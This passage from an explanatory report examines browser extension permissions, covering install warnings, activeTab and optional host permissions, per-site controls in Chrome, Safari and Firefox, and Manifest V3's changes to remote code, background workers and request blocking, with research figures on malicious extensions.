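The findings fit earlier work on phones. Kariryaa and colleagues cite an Android study in which 17 percent of participants paid attention to permissions while installing an app, and only 3 percent of people in an online survey could answer questions about permissions correctly. There seems to be little newer evidence on extensions. *A Systematic Survey of Empirical User Studies of Unintentional Information Disclosure* (2025) still cites the 2021 survey as its example of research on what users know about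 extensions' access to data.

### A warning on most useful extensions

Even users who fully understood the warning would learn little from it about whether a popular extension was safe, because most popular extensions show the same one.

As a rough illustration, suppose that 3 percent of extensions are malicious, about the share Seetharam and colleagues found in their AI-themed collection, and that all of the malicious ones trigger the all-sites warning. If 71 percent of legitimate extensions trigger it too, the warning raises the chance that an extension is malicious only from 3 percent to just over 4 percent. If just 11 percent of legitimate extensions triggered it, the chance would rise to about 22 percent, and a careful user would have good reason to stop.

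The warning might therefore be quite informative about an obscure extension and nearly useless for a popular one. But users see the same words for both, and they mostly learn what those words mean from popular extensions that turn out to be fine. A malicious developer can also avoid the warning by requesting access to fewer sites. Liu and colleagues' password-stealing extension, Bang!, needed access to only one bank's site.

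Many Adblock Plus users reacted to the warning by asking whether the extension was spying on them. Palant's team had to explain that Chrome describes blocking ads as changing data on all websites. The extension could also have read that data. Palant wrote that it didn't because the developers were "good people", not because the permission system stopped it. He thought that many users had learned to ignore the warnings and that others had become scared enough to stop using extensions. Some of the remaining users installed only well-known brands, which means they were judging the developer rather than the permissions. Users could also learn to ignore approval prompts for AI agents if they see them constantly.

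Google's help page *Permissions requested by apps and extensions* explains that a warning "doesn't mean the app is dangerous, just that it can be". It rates access to data on all websites as a "medium alert", giving bank accounts as an example, and reserves "high alert" for programs that can also reach everything on the computer. That ranking makes sense for someone worried about the files on their computer, but much less for someone whose mail, money and documents are all behind logins in the browser.

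Palant went further and called the prompt "security theater" that let Google shift the blame to users and save money on reviews. A Chromium developer replied in the comments that the team had not designed it for that purpose. Palant accepted this and admitted he had exaggerated, but maintained that the result was bad for users. He wanted reviewers to check whether an extension did what it claimed, so the browser could show users that somebody had checked.

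Heule and colleagues proposed making warnings rare. In their design, the browser would track which sites an extension had read from and restrict where it could then send data. An extension that counts unread Gmail messages could contact Gmail but could not then contact an unknown server, so it could not leak the mail and would need no warning. To save a recipe to a note-taking service, the user would choose a "Share with..." command in the browser's own menu, and the browser would pass on only what the user had selected. The remaining warnings could appear just before the data left the browser, when the user could see what the extension was about to send.

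This was a position paper with a preliminary design, so it didn't test how many real extensions would keep working. The design also protects secrets better than it prevents unwanted actions. For example, if a malicious Gmail extension could still contact Gmail as the user, it might be able to delete messages but not leak them.

### What the warnings still do

Warnings can influence developers even when users don't understand them. Google's *Permission warning guidelines* tells developers that users are more likely to install extensions that request only relevant permissions, and recommends alternatives that avoid an alarming warning. Developers who fear losing installations have a reason to use those alternatives. In *Manifest 3 Permissions on Update* (2023), a developer named Flo asked how many users an extension might lose if its permissions changed.

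It is hard to tell how much good this pressure does. Google gives no figures for its claim about installations, and the finding that about 60 percent of extensions fell short of least privilege suggests the pressure is often too weak. It may work best on small extensions. Other developers told Palant that users were noticeably more distrustful of extensions outside the store's "Most popular" list. A well-known ad blocker can probably show the all-sites warning without losing many users, while an unknown recipe saver might gain users by requesting access only to cooking sites.

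When they see the warning, users can also ask whether the extension needs access to all sites to work, as the consumer technology site Techlicious suggests. A grammar checker might need the text a user writes, but a PDF converter doesn't need to read the user's email. Asking this can help users avoid extensions that request too much access, but it won't expose a malicious extension that has a plausible reason for the access.

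The permission list behind the warning is more useful to people who examine extensions professionally. Kariryaa and colleagues note that most extension stores use automated review and may follow it with a manual review, especially when an extension requests sensitive permissions. A reviewer can start with the manifest and ask why an extension for saving recipes requests access to browser cookies. The manifest is also more reliable than the store description because the browser enforces it.

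Company administrators can use the same information to decide which extensions to allow. LayerX sorted the extensions in its customers' browsers by their permissions and rated only 2.9 percent as low-risk. It also found that AI extensions were three times as likely as others to have cookie access. An administrator with a list like this could start with the extensions that can access both cookies and every site, a combination that Chrome's install warning doesn't show.

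## Access by click and by site: activeTab, optional permissions and user controls

Chrome's install warning makes users decide about every site at once, before they have tried the extension. Browsers also offer ways to delay that decision until the user wants to use the extension on a particular page. Developers can build some of these into an extension, and users can impose others on an extension whose manifest requests access to every site.

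### Access to one tab after a click

The `activeTab` permission gives an extension temporary access to the current tab after the user invokes the extension there. The recipe-saving extension could use it in place of access to all sites:

```json
{
  "name": "Recipe Saver",
  "version": "2.0",
  "manifest_version": 3,
  "permissions": ["activeTab", "scripting", "storage"],
  "background": {"service_worker": "save.js"},
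  "action": {"default_title": "Save this recipe"}
}
```

Someone who installs this version sees no warning. When they click the extension's toolbar icon on a recipe page, Chrome lets the extension run a script in that page to read the ingredients. The extension gets no access to a bank account open in another tab.

Google says the user can turn this access on by clicking the extension's toolbar icon, choosing its item in the right-click menu, pressing its keyboard shortcut or accepting a suggestion from it in the address bar. The extension can then read the page's address and title, run scripts in the page if it also has the `scripting` permission, and intercept the tab's requests to that site. According to Chromium, it can also capture an image of the tab.

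Access under activeTab ends when the user closes the tab or navigates to another site in that tab. In Google's example, an extension invoked on example.com keeps its access when the user moves to example.com/foo but loses it when they go to chromium.org. Because access continues across pages of the same origin, someone who uses an extension to save a bank statement also gives it access to the bank's payment page until they leave the site. Chrome doesn't store the grant, so the user has to click again on the next visit.

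Chrome doesn't need to show an install warning for `activeTab` because installing the extension doesn't give it access to any page. It gets access only when the user, who can see which page is open, deliberately invokes it. Google's documentation gives the example of a web clipper, an extension that saves parts of web pages. Without `activeTab`, the clipper would need permanent access to every site in case the user wanted to clip something there. Anyone who took over the extension would get that access too, whereas an attacker limited to `activeTab` has to wait for the user to invoke the extension.

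The click shows that the user wants the extension to do something on the page, but it doesn't limit what the extension does there. An extension posing as a translator can still copy a user's mail if the user clicks its icon to translate a message.

### Jobs that can't wait for a click

An ad blocker has to act while a page is loading. By the time the user could click its icon, the ads would have appeared and the advertisers' servers would have received the requests. An extension that warns about fraudulent sites also has to run without a click, because it is meant for users who haven't recognized the fraud. gHacks' *Chrome*, an article on Google's plans for its extensions menu, distinguishes content blockers, which run on page load, from translation or look-up tools, which may not need access to every site all the time.

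A password manager could work with `activeTab` if it only fills in a login form after the user clicks its icon, but it needs access beforehand to recognise the form by itself, fill it in when the page opens and offer to save a new password.

`activeTab` also suits programs that stay on one site. An AI agent comparing hotel prices would lose access whenever it followed a link to another site, and the user would have to click again.

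### Requesting a site while running

An extension that needs lasting access to a few sites can request it one site at a time. Suppose Recipe Saver offers to save every recipe the user opens on their favourite cooking sites. Its developer can't know which sites those will be, so the manifest's `optional_host_permissions` key lists `https://*/*`, meaning any encrypted site. This entry lets the extension request access to matching sites later, but grants no access at installation.

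When the user opens a cooking site and clicks the extension's "Always save from this site" button, the extension passes the site's address to a browser function, `permissions.request()`, and Chrome displays its own prompt. If the user accepts, the extension can access that site on future visits without another click. If the user refuses, a well-written extension keeps working without the feature.

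According to Google, an extension can make this request only in response to a user gesture, such as clicking a button. The rule prevents an extension from showing prompts whenever its code runs, perhaps repeatedly until the user gives in. It also means users usually see the prompt just after asking for the feature that needs the access. *Chrome Manifest v3 host permission is not a good idea* (Shridhar TL, 2022) describes how the developer of an extension for Jira, a tool for tracking work, discovered the rule when his requests failed because a background process had triggered them.

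Extensions can also give up permissions they no longer need, but Chrome usually restores a permission without a prompt if the extension requests it again. An attacker who took over the extension could therefore probably regain access the next time the user clicked something in it.

Developers can't make every permission optional. An extension that uses `debugger` or `proxy`, for example, has to request that permission at installation, even if few users need the feature that depends on it.

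Optional permissions also spare developers the prompt that disables an extension after an update until the user agrees. Maddock's *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* describes an update that instead added a required permission to change settings such as sites' access to cookies and the microphone. The developer lost 50,000 users in a few days, compared with about 700 uninstalls on an average day.

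Listing exact sites in advance can also put users off. In *Revisiting permission prompt for Firefox extensions*, Palant (2017) describes narrowing the access of his extension for fixing links in search results. A test version of Firefox then asked users to approve three Yandex domains and "197 other domains". One user complained in a review that the developers should reread the name of their extension, Google search link fix. Access to 200 named sites is much narrower than access to the whole web, but the prompt made the request look stranger.

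For a while, Manifest V3 made it harder for developers to use optional site access. In *MV3 broad host permissions question* (Carothers, 2021), a developer pointed out that the new format had a separate key for host permissions but no optional version of it. To request sites he couldn't name in advance, he had to declare access to all of them as required, which left nothing to request later. Shridhar TL had been requesting individual Jira sites under the old format. When he moved to Manifest V3, his users saw a security warning and sent him "lots of mails". Chrome 102 added the `optional_host_permissions` key in 2022. According to Mozilla's *Add optional_host_permissions in mv3*, Safari also supported the key, and the browser makers agreed on it as the common standard.

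### Chrome's site controls

With `activeTab` and optional permissions, the user depends on the developer to choose narrow access. Google gave users some control of their own in Chrome 70. *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by default*, published on the Chromium Blog on 1 October 2018, announced the change and explained that host permissions had led to "a broad range of misuse - both malicious and unintentional" because they let extensions read and change sites automatically.

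The user can set each extension to run in one of three ways:

- **On click.** The extension gets access to a site only when the user clicks its icon there, much as if it had used `activeTab`.
- **On specific sites.** The extension runs automatically on sites the user has chosen, and on click elsewhere.
- **On all sites.** The extension runs automatically on every site its manifest requests.

These settings apply even when the manifest lists the sites as required. Chromium calls the access that the user has held back "withheld permissions". With the site controls, it is no longer enough for a host permission to be active and listed in the manifest. The user must also have granted it:

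current permissions = active permissions ∩ (required ∪ optional permissions) ∩ permissions the user has granted at runtime

The symbol ∩ means that a permission must be in both sets, and ∪ that it may be in either. If Recipe Saver's manifest requests every site and the user allows two cooking sites, the extension can run automatically only on those two. The user also can't accidentally give an extension more than it requested. If an extension requests only Google Maps and the user allows all of Google's sites, the extension still gets only Google Maps.

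Withholding access can break an extension in ways that are hard for a user to diagnose. Google's developer guide *User controls for host permissions* explains that Chrome marks an extension's icon when the extension tries to run on a page it can't access. The user can click to allow it, but may have to reload the page if the script was supposed to run early. If the extension's background code tries to read a site's cookies or fetch a page, the request fails, and Chrome doesn't mark the icon because there is no tab to connect with the request. A shopping extension that checks prices in the background might stop finding any, and the user would have no obvious reason to look at its site settings.

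Google did not change existing users' settings when it introduced the controls. In 2024, Google confirmed in *Prepare your extension as we begin testing a new extensions menu* that Chrome still gave extensions access to every site they requested at installation, although it had once planned to withhold site access by default under Manifest V3. Users who want the narrower settings therefore have to find them. Microsoft offers similar controls in its Edge browser.

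### Safari's grants by site and by day

When the user visits a site where a Safari extension requests access, Safari adds a badge to the extension's toolbar button. The user can click the button and decide whether to allow access. Safari doesn't list the requested sites when the user installs the extension.

Apple's instructions for developers describe the choices slightly differently. *Managing Safari web extension permissions* lists access for a single use, for the day or for all websites, and the option to refuse. *Adjusting website access permissions* lists access for 24 hours on the current site, always on that site, or always on every site. In both, the user can later set each site to Ask, Allow or Deny.

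A one-day grant suits someone who needs an extension for a short project and would probably forget to remove its access. But in Safari 17 and later, a grant for one site also covers that site in the user's other profiles and in private browsing. Someone who lets an extension read their personal mail might therefore also let it read a work account on the same mail site, even if they keep work in a separate profile.

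Some developers ask users to skip these choices. Clay, which makes a personal contact manager, tells users to choose "Always Allow on Every Website" in Safari. Its extension looks for people the user may know on LinkedIn, in Gmail and on any site connected with them. Clay says full access also avoids repeated permission requests. A user who follows this advice gives the extension the same access that Chrome would have granted at installation.

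### Firefox's change of course

In *Manifest v3 in Firefox* (2022), Mozilla said it planned to make all site access optional for Manifest V3 extensions, so users would have to opt in, and to encourage developers to manage without permanent access to every site. Site access allowed extensions to provide powerful features, but Mozilla had also seen misuse that affected users' privacy. It had not yet decided how to handle privacy and security extensions, which may need to act on every site to protect the user.

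From Firefox 109, installing a Manifest V3 extension no longer gave it access to the sites listed in its manifest, and the install prompt didn't mention them. Users could grant access through a new extensions button in the toolbar. Durand (2022) presented this button in *Intent to soft-ship* as a way to review and change an extension's access to a page while working on that page.

Developers objected even when their extensions needed only one site. Nygaard (2022), who had written an extension for the photo-sharing site Flickr, thought it was "kind of lame" that users couldn't grant access to Flickr during installation and would have to do so on their next visit to the site.

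Others had extensions that needed access before the user did anything. In Mozilla's *Offer controls for MV3 host permissions during install flow*, a discussion on its bug tracker, Danny Lin described a malicious-site blocker that had to download its blocklist when the user installed it. The extension couldn't request permission then because there had been no user gesture. Rob Wu of Mozilla suggested opening a tab with an explanation and a button for granting access. Lin replied that users might miss the tab or forget to press the button, leaving them with a blocker that didn't work.

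The rule also gave developers a reason to stay with Manifest V2, which Firefox continued to support and which granted site access at installation. In a forum thread on Mozilla's *Manifest V3 Updates*, one developer said he was staying with Manifest V2 because the only sign of a permission request under Manifest V3 was "a tiny blue glowing dot" on the extensions button. His users therefore couldn't revoke his extension's site access, as they could have under Manifest V3.

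Mozilla changed the opt-in rule in Firefox 127, released in June 2024. Since then, the install prompt has listed a Manifest V3 extension's host permissions, and accepting the prompt grants them. Mozilla's *Manifest V3 Updates* (2024) explains that the change was made because users and developers considered the old rule "a major hurdle" for these extensions. Users can still revoke access at any time, so developers still have to handle cases where an extension lacks it.

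The engineer who made the change described it in Mozilla's *Grant origin permissions during install for mv3* as a stopgap. Mozilla was working on a new install prompt that would let users choose individual sites. Its developers expected to select the sites by default only for extensions that requested a small number, probably up to six or ten. An extension like Nygaard's would then work as soon as it was installed, but users would have to grant access themselves to an extension that requested every site.

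Updates remained a weak point. According to Mozilla, Firefox doesn't show users the new host permissions that an update requests. Mozilla's *Consider including origins in update prompt for mv3 extensions* records that developers hesitated to add them to the update prompt because updates that wait for users to accept new permissions were already a "pain point".

In Firefox 153, released in July 2026, Mozilla also narrowed the all-sites permission by moving access to files on the user's computer into a separate permission, which is off by default (*Firefox 153 WebExtensions API updates*, 2026). This protects files such as a saved tax return from extensions that only need websites, but it doesn't change their access to sites where the user is signed in.

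### An example with 40 signed-in sites

Suppose a user is signed in to 40 sites and uses a web clipper extension on three of them every day. One morning, before the user has clicked anything, an attacker takes over the extension. Using these invented numbers, the table shows how many of the user's accounts the attacker could reach under each setting.

| Setting | Accounts within reach before the user clicks | Accounts reached by the end of the day | When access ends |
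|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 40 | 40 | When the user changes the setting or removes the extension |
| Specific sites (the three the user clips from) | 3 | 3 | When the user changes the setting or removes the extension |
| One-day grants, as in Safari | 0, if earlier grants have expired | 3 | A day after each grant |
| On click, or `activeTab` | 0 | 3 | When the user closes the tab or leaves the site |

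With access to all sites, the attacker can use the extension's background code to request signed-in pages from all 40 sites without waiting for the user to visit them. If the extension only gets access on click, the attacker gets one site at a time, perhaps for a few minutes. That may be long enough to copy a lot of mail, which the attacker keeps after the user closes the tab.

How much access on click protects users depends on how many different sites they clip from. If a user clips from the same three sites every day, the other 37 accounts stay safe however long the attacker controls the extension. But an attacker reaches all 40 by the fourteenth day if the user clips from three new sites each day. In that case, access on click mainly gives the browser maker time to discover the attack and remove the extension.

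The difference is greatest for extensions that people have forgotten. An extension with access to all sites can still reach all 40 accounts a year after the user last clicked it, while one with `activeTab` can't reach any.

Counting accounts also leaves out how much each one matters. If the user clips something from their mail, the attacker might find messages, such as password-reset links, that help them get into other accounts, so access to three sites including the user's mail could be worth more to an attacker than access to 20 sites without it.

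### Whether users should be able to refuse

Some developers think they should be able to insist on the access their extensions need. In *Default host permission grants during installation*, a discussion started by Vincent (2023), Uladzimir Yankovich, founder of the extension company Manganum, said his extension was broken without access to all sites. He said users who didn't accept that should not install it, because otherwise he would have to detect the problem and teach them how to fix it. He also doubted that users could make a sensible choice during installation, before they had seen what the extension did, and asked whether they were supposed to decide "based on phobias".

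Simeon Vincent, who had worked on Chrome extensions at Google, thought this was a better argument for granting no sites at installation. He compared site access to camera access on a phone, which new apps don't get automatically. A developer who wants it has to explain why, often when the user taps a camera button. Vincent advised users to try a new extension on a few unimportant sites and give it more access as they came to trust it.

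The comparison with Android persuaded Yankovich. He agreed that asking for dangerous permissions at the moment of use had worked well there because it applied to all apps, so users had quickly learned what to expect. He now thought that making all site access optional for every extension would be fair to everyone. It would also remove one of the developers' worries, that a cautious extension looks broken next to a competitor that works immediately.

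Competition can push developers the other way, toward broader permissions. In *Permission now requires "read and change all your data on all websites"?*, users of the AI extension ChatHub asked why it suddenly wanted access to every site. The reply was that its developers had looked at other AI extensions, including Monica and Sider, and requested similarly broad permissions. One user, who had just paid for the premium version, was disappointed, and another said they would stop using the extension. A commenter then found that users could limit it to specific sites in its settings.

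Google's Oliver Dunk told Yankovich that most extensions he had seen handled missing site access fairly well. He added that Chrome users could already restrict an extension's site access, so developers had to account for this whatever Google decided about installation.

But the browser can't make an extension work after a user has withheld access. Vincent pointed out that an extension could check its permissions and then limit its functions, disable itself or uninstall itself. He knew of no policy against this. Another developer, Jackie Han, jokingly posted code that would uninstall an extension as soon as the user revoked its access to a site it needed. Cuyler Stuwe seriously suggested sending users back to a checklist until they had accepted the necessary permissions. If a popular extension insisted on access to all sites in this way, users would have to accept everything or do without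 the extension, much as they do at installation.

### How many people use these options

There appear to be no published figures on how many Chrome users have changed an extension's site access, or how many developers have replaced access to all sites with `activeTab` or optional permissions. Vincent asked in 2023 whether Google would publish statistics from its tests of new controls, and Dunk replied that it was too early to commit.

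The closest public evidence on developers is the 2024 crawl by Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes. They found that 35.3 percent of Chrome extensions and 35.6 percent of Firefox extensions still declared some form of broad host permission, long after narrower options became available. Among extensions that could use the browser's cookie functions, 54.8 percent had access to the cookies of every site. Some developers had no alternative to broad access, and the crawl doesn't show how many others had switched to `activeTab`.

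The nearly equal shares also suggest that Mozilla's opt-in rule, in force until June 2024, hadn't led developers to request much less access in Firefox. This is weak evidence, because the rule didn't apply to Manifest V2 extensions and developers may publish the same extension for both browsers.

In November 2024 Google announced tests of a new extensions menu meant to make existing site controls easier to find, which suggests that few users had found them. The menu shows which extensions can access the current site and lets the user change this or block all extensions there. An extension without access can show an "Allow" request in the toolbar, and accepting it gives the extension lasting access to the site. Google warned developers that Chrome might limit requests from extensions that made too many.

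Developers who tried the menu were mostly unimpressed. *The new extensions menu is unwieldy due to overabundance of extraneous info* (woxxom, 2025) begins with the complaint that half of the menu's text described site access, which users needed to adjust "0.001% of the time". That number was a guess, but another developer described similar habits, installing extensions that seemed useful and trustworthy and removing those that didn't, with "no middle ground" of restricting one to certain sites. Stuwe, an experienced extension developer, couldn't tell whether the switch beside each extension turned it off everywhere or only on the current site.

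Dunk answered that the emphasis on site access was intentional, because many users gave extensions broad access without fully understanding what it meant. Google hoped to change their behaviour over time. He said Google had done a lot of user research, but woxxom objected that it had not shared its methods or results, so nobody outside the company could judge whether the menu was likely to work.

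Alexei Miagkov, another participant, thought the whole approach was misplaced. He argued that most users assume somebody has vetted the extensions in the Chrome Web Store, and that they just want the extensions to be safe. If the browser shows them settings they didn't ask for, he said, they may accidentally agree to something just to make the settings go away. He considered it absurd to expect users to protect themselves by partly trusting an extension. Dunk accepted that there was no easy solution and hoped to make things "incrementally better".

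In February 2025, Google was not yet testing the menu in the stable version of Chrome that most people use. Google's *What's new*, its running list of changes for extension developers, described the menu as experimental later that year and had listed no general release by September 2026.

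## Manifest V3: what Chrome changed and what it left alone

While Google was giving users more control over site access, it was also rebuilding Chrome's extension platform. The new version, Manifest V3, forbids extensions from running code they download after installation and stops their background code when it is idle. Most extensions that block network requests must now give Chrome a list of rules instead of evaluating each request themselves. Google also planned to withhold site access from newly installed extensions. That would have protected signed-in accounts more directly than the other changes, but Google didn't ship it with Manifest V3.

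### From the first draft to the end of Manifest V2

Google announced Manifest V3 in November 2018, according to *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), a study of ad blockers from Goethe University Frankfurt. Developers criticised the draft design document, and Google released a beta version in December 2020. Google planned to retire Manifest V2 in January 2023 but postponed this to address developers' concerns.

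Developers were slow to switch to Manifest V3. *Manifest V3 Unveiled* (Pantelaios and Kapravelos, 2024) reports that fewer than 5 percent of extensions had moved before Google paused its plans in 2023. By early 2024, nine out of ten new uploads used Manifest V3. About 3,100 extensions had switched and then gone back.

Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* gives these dates for the phase-out:

| Date | What happened to Manifest V2 extensions |
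|---|---|
| January 2022 | The Chrome Web Store stopped accepting new public or unlisted ones |
| June 2022 | The store stopped accepting new private ones |
| 3 June 2024 | Test versions of Chrome began warning users who had them |
| 9 October 2024 | Google began disabling them in the stable version, though users could turn them back on |
| 31 March 2025 | Chrome had disabled them by default for all users, who could still turn them back on |
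| 24 July 2025 | With Chrome 138, users could no longer turn them back on |
| 31 August 2026 | The store removed all that remained |

Companies could keep Manifest V2 extensions running on their own computers until Chrome 139. TechSpot reports that some users kept the old extensions working through compatibility flags, which Google scheduled for removal in Chrome 150 and 151. Devlin Cronin, who works on Chrome's extension system, said that Google couldn't support Manifest V2 forever and that the old code had become too complex to maintain.

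### The ban on remotely hosted code

Under Manifest V2, a malicious developer could submit a harmless extension for review, then have it download a harmful script from the developer's server and run it on users' computers. Reviewers never saw the script, and the developer could change it at any time. In *Experimental Security Analysis of Sensitive Data Access by Browser Extensions*, Nayak, Khandelwal and colleagues describe how earlier researchers got an extension into the Chrome Web Store that downloaded the code for a phishing attack after installation.

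Manifest V3 requires developers to include all of an extension's code in the package they submit. It also forbids `eval()`, a function that runs text as code, because an extension could otherwise download a script as text and run it. Google's 2012 policy had already banned such functions by default, but developers could make an exception in the manifest, which Manifest V3 no longer allows. Seetharam and colleagues show that Chrome now blocks `eval()` even when the code only prints "Hello World".

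Manifest V3 bans extensions from running code downloaded from a server, but they can still download data. A recipe extension can download a list showing where each cooking site puts its ingredients, so that it keeps working when a site changes its layout. It can also show the user an interface that runs on the developer's server. Reviewers can read the extension's code, but they can't know what the server will send after the review.

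### Background code that stops when idle

Many Manifest V2 extensions had a background page, an invisible web page that could run for as long as the browser was open. Manifest V3 replaced it with a service worker, which stops when idle. Seetharam and colleagues consider this a security improvement because malware can't keep running as easily. The improvement is probably small, since a malicious extension can start again whenever the user opens a page with data worth stealing.

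Google's argument for service workers was mainly about performance. In *Iterating on Manifest V3*, Cronin (2019) wrote that a permanently running process with its own DOM used a lot of resources. This might go unnoticed on a powerful computer, but it could slow down an old or cheap one considerably.

The change worried developers of ad blockers, which need to be ready whenever a page loads. If the service worker was still starting up, ads might appear briefly before the extension removed them. Google later changed how long service workers could run. The company behind Adblock Plus began testing its extension by stopping the service worker at unexpected moments.

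### How Chrome blocks a request

Suppose a news page includes a script from tracker.example, a company that records what people read. Under Manifest V2, an ad blocker could stop the script with a browser function called blocking webRequest. Chrome paused the request and sent its address to the extension, whose code looked the address up in its lists and had Chrome cancel the request. The extension therefore had to receive the address of every request it might block, and its code could also delay or redirect requests.

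Manifest V3 replaced this method with declarativeNetRequest, in which the extension gives Chrome its rules in advance. The rule for the tracker might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": 1,
  "action": {"type": "block"},
  "condition": {
    "urlFilter": "||tracker.example^",
    "resourceTypes": ["script"]
  }
}
```

The `urlFilter` line matches tracker.example and its subdomains, and the line below it limits the rule to scripts. When the news page requests the script, Chrome compares the address with the rule and cancels the request. It doesn't have to run any of the extension's code or send the extension the address.

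An ad blocker that only blocks requests this way doesn't need a host permission, so it can't read the user's mail or bank account. This is a gain for least privilege, because ad blockers had been one of the main reasons users gave extensions access to every site. But the gain depends on developers giving up the access they had before. According to Google, an extension still needs host permissions to redirect requests or change their headers (extra information sent with each request). It also needs access to a page to remove the empty spaces left by blocked ads.

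Manifest V3 didn't stop extensions from observing requests. An extension with the `webRequest` permission and host permissions can still see the addresses of requests as the browser makes them, although most extensions can no longer use `webRequest` to block them. Host permissions still let an extension read the pages themselves.

An extension can leave request blocking to Chrome and still read the pages a user visits. In *DNR permission should be implicit when host permissions were accepted*, a developer posted a draft Manifest V3 manifest for an extension that simplifies Gmail. It included a file of rules, `trackers.json`, which Chrome would use to block trackers without showing the extension any requests. It also included a content script that ran on every Gmail page and could read the user's mail.

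Chrome limits how many rules extensions can include. *Privacy vs. Profit* gives the limits as 30,000 rules per extension and 330,000 across all the extensions in a browser. Chrome guarantees each extension 30,000 rules, although the paper calls that number a maximum. An extension with longer lists can use more of the shared total if there is room, so ad blocker developers worried that someone who installed several ad blockers might leave each with too few rules.

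### The plan to withhold site access

The early design document proposed much tighter limits on host permissions than Manifest V3 eventually imposed. Howard (2020), in *A question about &lt;all_urls&gt; host permissions in MV3*, quotes a passage saying that Google wanted `activeTab`-style access to be the default. Extensions would be "unable to request `<all_urls>`", and users would choose which sites to invoke them on.

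Jon Howard developed an extension that highlighted offers at more than 4,000 retailers. The list kept changing, so he couldn't realistically put every shop in the manifest, and he asked whether he could still request access to all sites. Simeon Vincent, then at Google, replied that Howard could, but that Chrome would set each newly installed extension to run only when the user clicked it. The user could then grant broader access. The change would apply to Manifest V2 extensions too, but extensions already installed would keep their access.

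In August 2021, Vincent told Carothers and other developers that the change wasn't ready because the user interface had taken longer than expected. He called the rethinking of host permissions "one of the foundational motivations for Manifest V3". Google had already given host permissions their own key in the manifest to prepare for the new system. The key shipped, but Chrome still gave extensions access to the sites listed there at installation.

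A Manifest V3 extension with access to all sites can read the same signed-in pages that its Manifest V2 version could, unless the user has restricted it with Chrome's site controls.

### The dispute over ad blocking

Cronin made Google's case in February 2019. He wrote that nearly half of desktop users had extensions, that abuse had risen sharply, and that user research and actual attacks had shown install warnings weren't enough. Google wanted extensions to do jobs such as blocking content without access to all of a user's data. Cronin denied that Google had ever intended to break ad blockers.

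*Manifest V3* (Koldaev, 2019), a thread on Chromium's extensions forum, began with the draft's limit of 30,000 rules, which developers of ad blockers considered too low. Security companies joined the discussion. Stefano Traverso, chief technical officer of Ermes Cyber Security, said that a list of phishing sites could have millions of entries and that his company had to add new ones immediately. Claudio Guarnieri of Amnesty International was working on an extension to protect people at risk of targeted attacks and feared that it would stop working properly.

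Giorgio Maone, who developed NoScript, had spent more than a year adapting it for Chrome. He proposed that Chrome keep both blocking methods and warn users at installation about the disadvantages of the older one. Ivan Koldaev suggested letting extensions supply small filtering programs with strict limits on time and memory. Either idea would have kept more flexibility than a list of rules, but Maone's relied on install warnings, which Cronin described as insufficient a few weeks later.

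Other critics questioned whether the change would improve security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Raymond Hill, the developer of uBlock Origin, argued that malicious extensions mostly need to read data, not block requests. Ghostery, which makes a tracker blocker, likewise argued that Google was removing the webRequest function's ability to block requests but leaving its ability to observe them, so someone could build "the exact same malicious extension" under Manifest V3.

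Ghostery considered one possible answer, that if legitimate blockers switched to declared rules, reviewers could be stricter with any extension that still observed requests. But it thought Google could achieve this by adding the new method and encouraging developers to use it, without removing the old one.

The critics were right that the change wouldn't stop an extension from stealing data it already had permission to read. Ghostery's alternative is less convincing. Developers had often kept broad access when narrower options were available, so Google had some reason to make the new method compulsory. But the requirement covered only how extensions blocked requests. Giving up access to pages mattered more for users' accounts, and Google left that voluntary.

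Google also makes much of its money from advertising, so many people suspected its motives. One participant in Koldaev's discussion said Google wanted to control which ads got through. Android Police (2019) quoted a threat to file an antitrust complaint if the plan went ahead. *Privacy vs. Profit* points out that outsiders can't determine Google's motives because its internal decisions aren't public.

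### Google's revisions

Google changed several parts of the draft. Cronin promised to raise the limit, let extensions add and remove rules while running, and let them modify requests, such as by removing cookies, as well as block them. He still wanted a limit because people kept adding rules to blocking lists but rarely removed old ones. He cited research showing that 90 percent of the blocking rules in EasyList, a widely used list, did nothing in common situations. *Agentic AI* (2026) reports the same figure and adds that rules blocking harmless content by mistake could remain for weeks or months.

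By June 2019 the proposed limit was 150,000 rules. In *Blog posts on the motivations for webRequest changes* (2019), Andrey Meshkov, the chief technology officer of the ad blocker AdGuard, said this was better but still not enough. He saw no technical reason for the number, since existing ad blockers ran equally fast with 150,000 or 300,000 rules. He also wanted extensions to be allowed to add as many rules while running as they could include in their package. A blocker that can add only a few rules while running has to wait for a package update to block a large batch of new trackers.

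Meshkov later became more positive. Google's *Resuming the transition to Manifest V3* quotes him as saying that browser makers were listening to developers and that he hoped ad blockers would "continue being up to the task". Google chose the quotation to support its decision to restart the phase-out, so it doesn't show what developers in general thought. Mozilla, by contrast, designed its version of Manifest V3 to preserve what ad blockers could do.

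### Malicious extensions before and after

Pantelaios and Kapravelos tested Manifest V3 on 517 malicious extensions written for Manifest V2. They identified the extensions from seven years of reports and found most of the code in their own archive of 289,000 extensions. They spent about 15 minutes checking each one by hand, then converted it to Manifest V3 with a program that rewrote the manifest and replaced functions that no longer existed. They ran each converted extension in an automated browser on sites it had permission to access, and counted it as still active if it tried to contact an address on their lists of malicious, advertising and tracking sites.

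Only 154 extensions (29.8 percent) were still active after conversion. The researchers then added a workaround in which the extension inserted one of its own files into a web page, and that file made the page load a script from an outside server. Because the browser treated the script as part of the page, the extension didn't have to run remote code itself. With this change, 290 extensions (56.1 percent) were active. None of the categories of malicious behaviour, which included stealing passwords and replacing ads, disappeared completely.

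The drop to 29.8 percent probably overstates how much Manifest V3 protects users. The conversion program couldn't handle every extension, and the researchers say harmless extensions would have been just as likely to break, though they didn't convert a group of harmless ones for comparison. A real attacker would also repair a broken extension by hand. On the other hand, the test measured only what the extensions could do in the browser, and store reviewers might notice the workaround and reject some of the 290.

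Pantelaios and Kapravelos also report in a table that 454 of the 517 malicious extensions, or 87.8 percent, used `eval()`, a function that Manifest V3 forbids. Elsewhere they describe 87.8 percent as the share of browser functions associated with malicious behaviour that Manifest V3 removed, but the table counts extensions, not functions. It also doesn't show whether the attackers needed `eval()`.

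The AI-themed extensions that Seetharam and colleagues collected are better evidence of what attackers do now. The 154 malicious ones they found all came out in 2025, three years after the Chrome Web Store stopped accepting new public Manifest V2 extensions, so they presumably all used Manifest V3. The researchers even list declarativeNetRequest as a warning sign, because its rules can redirect a user's traffic as well as block it. No study appears to have used the same method before and after the change to find out whether malicious extensions became less common.

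### Ad blockers under the new rules

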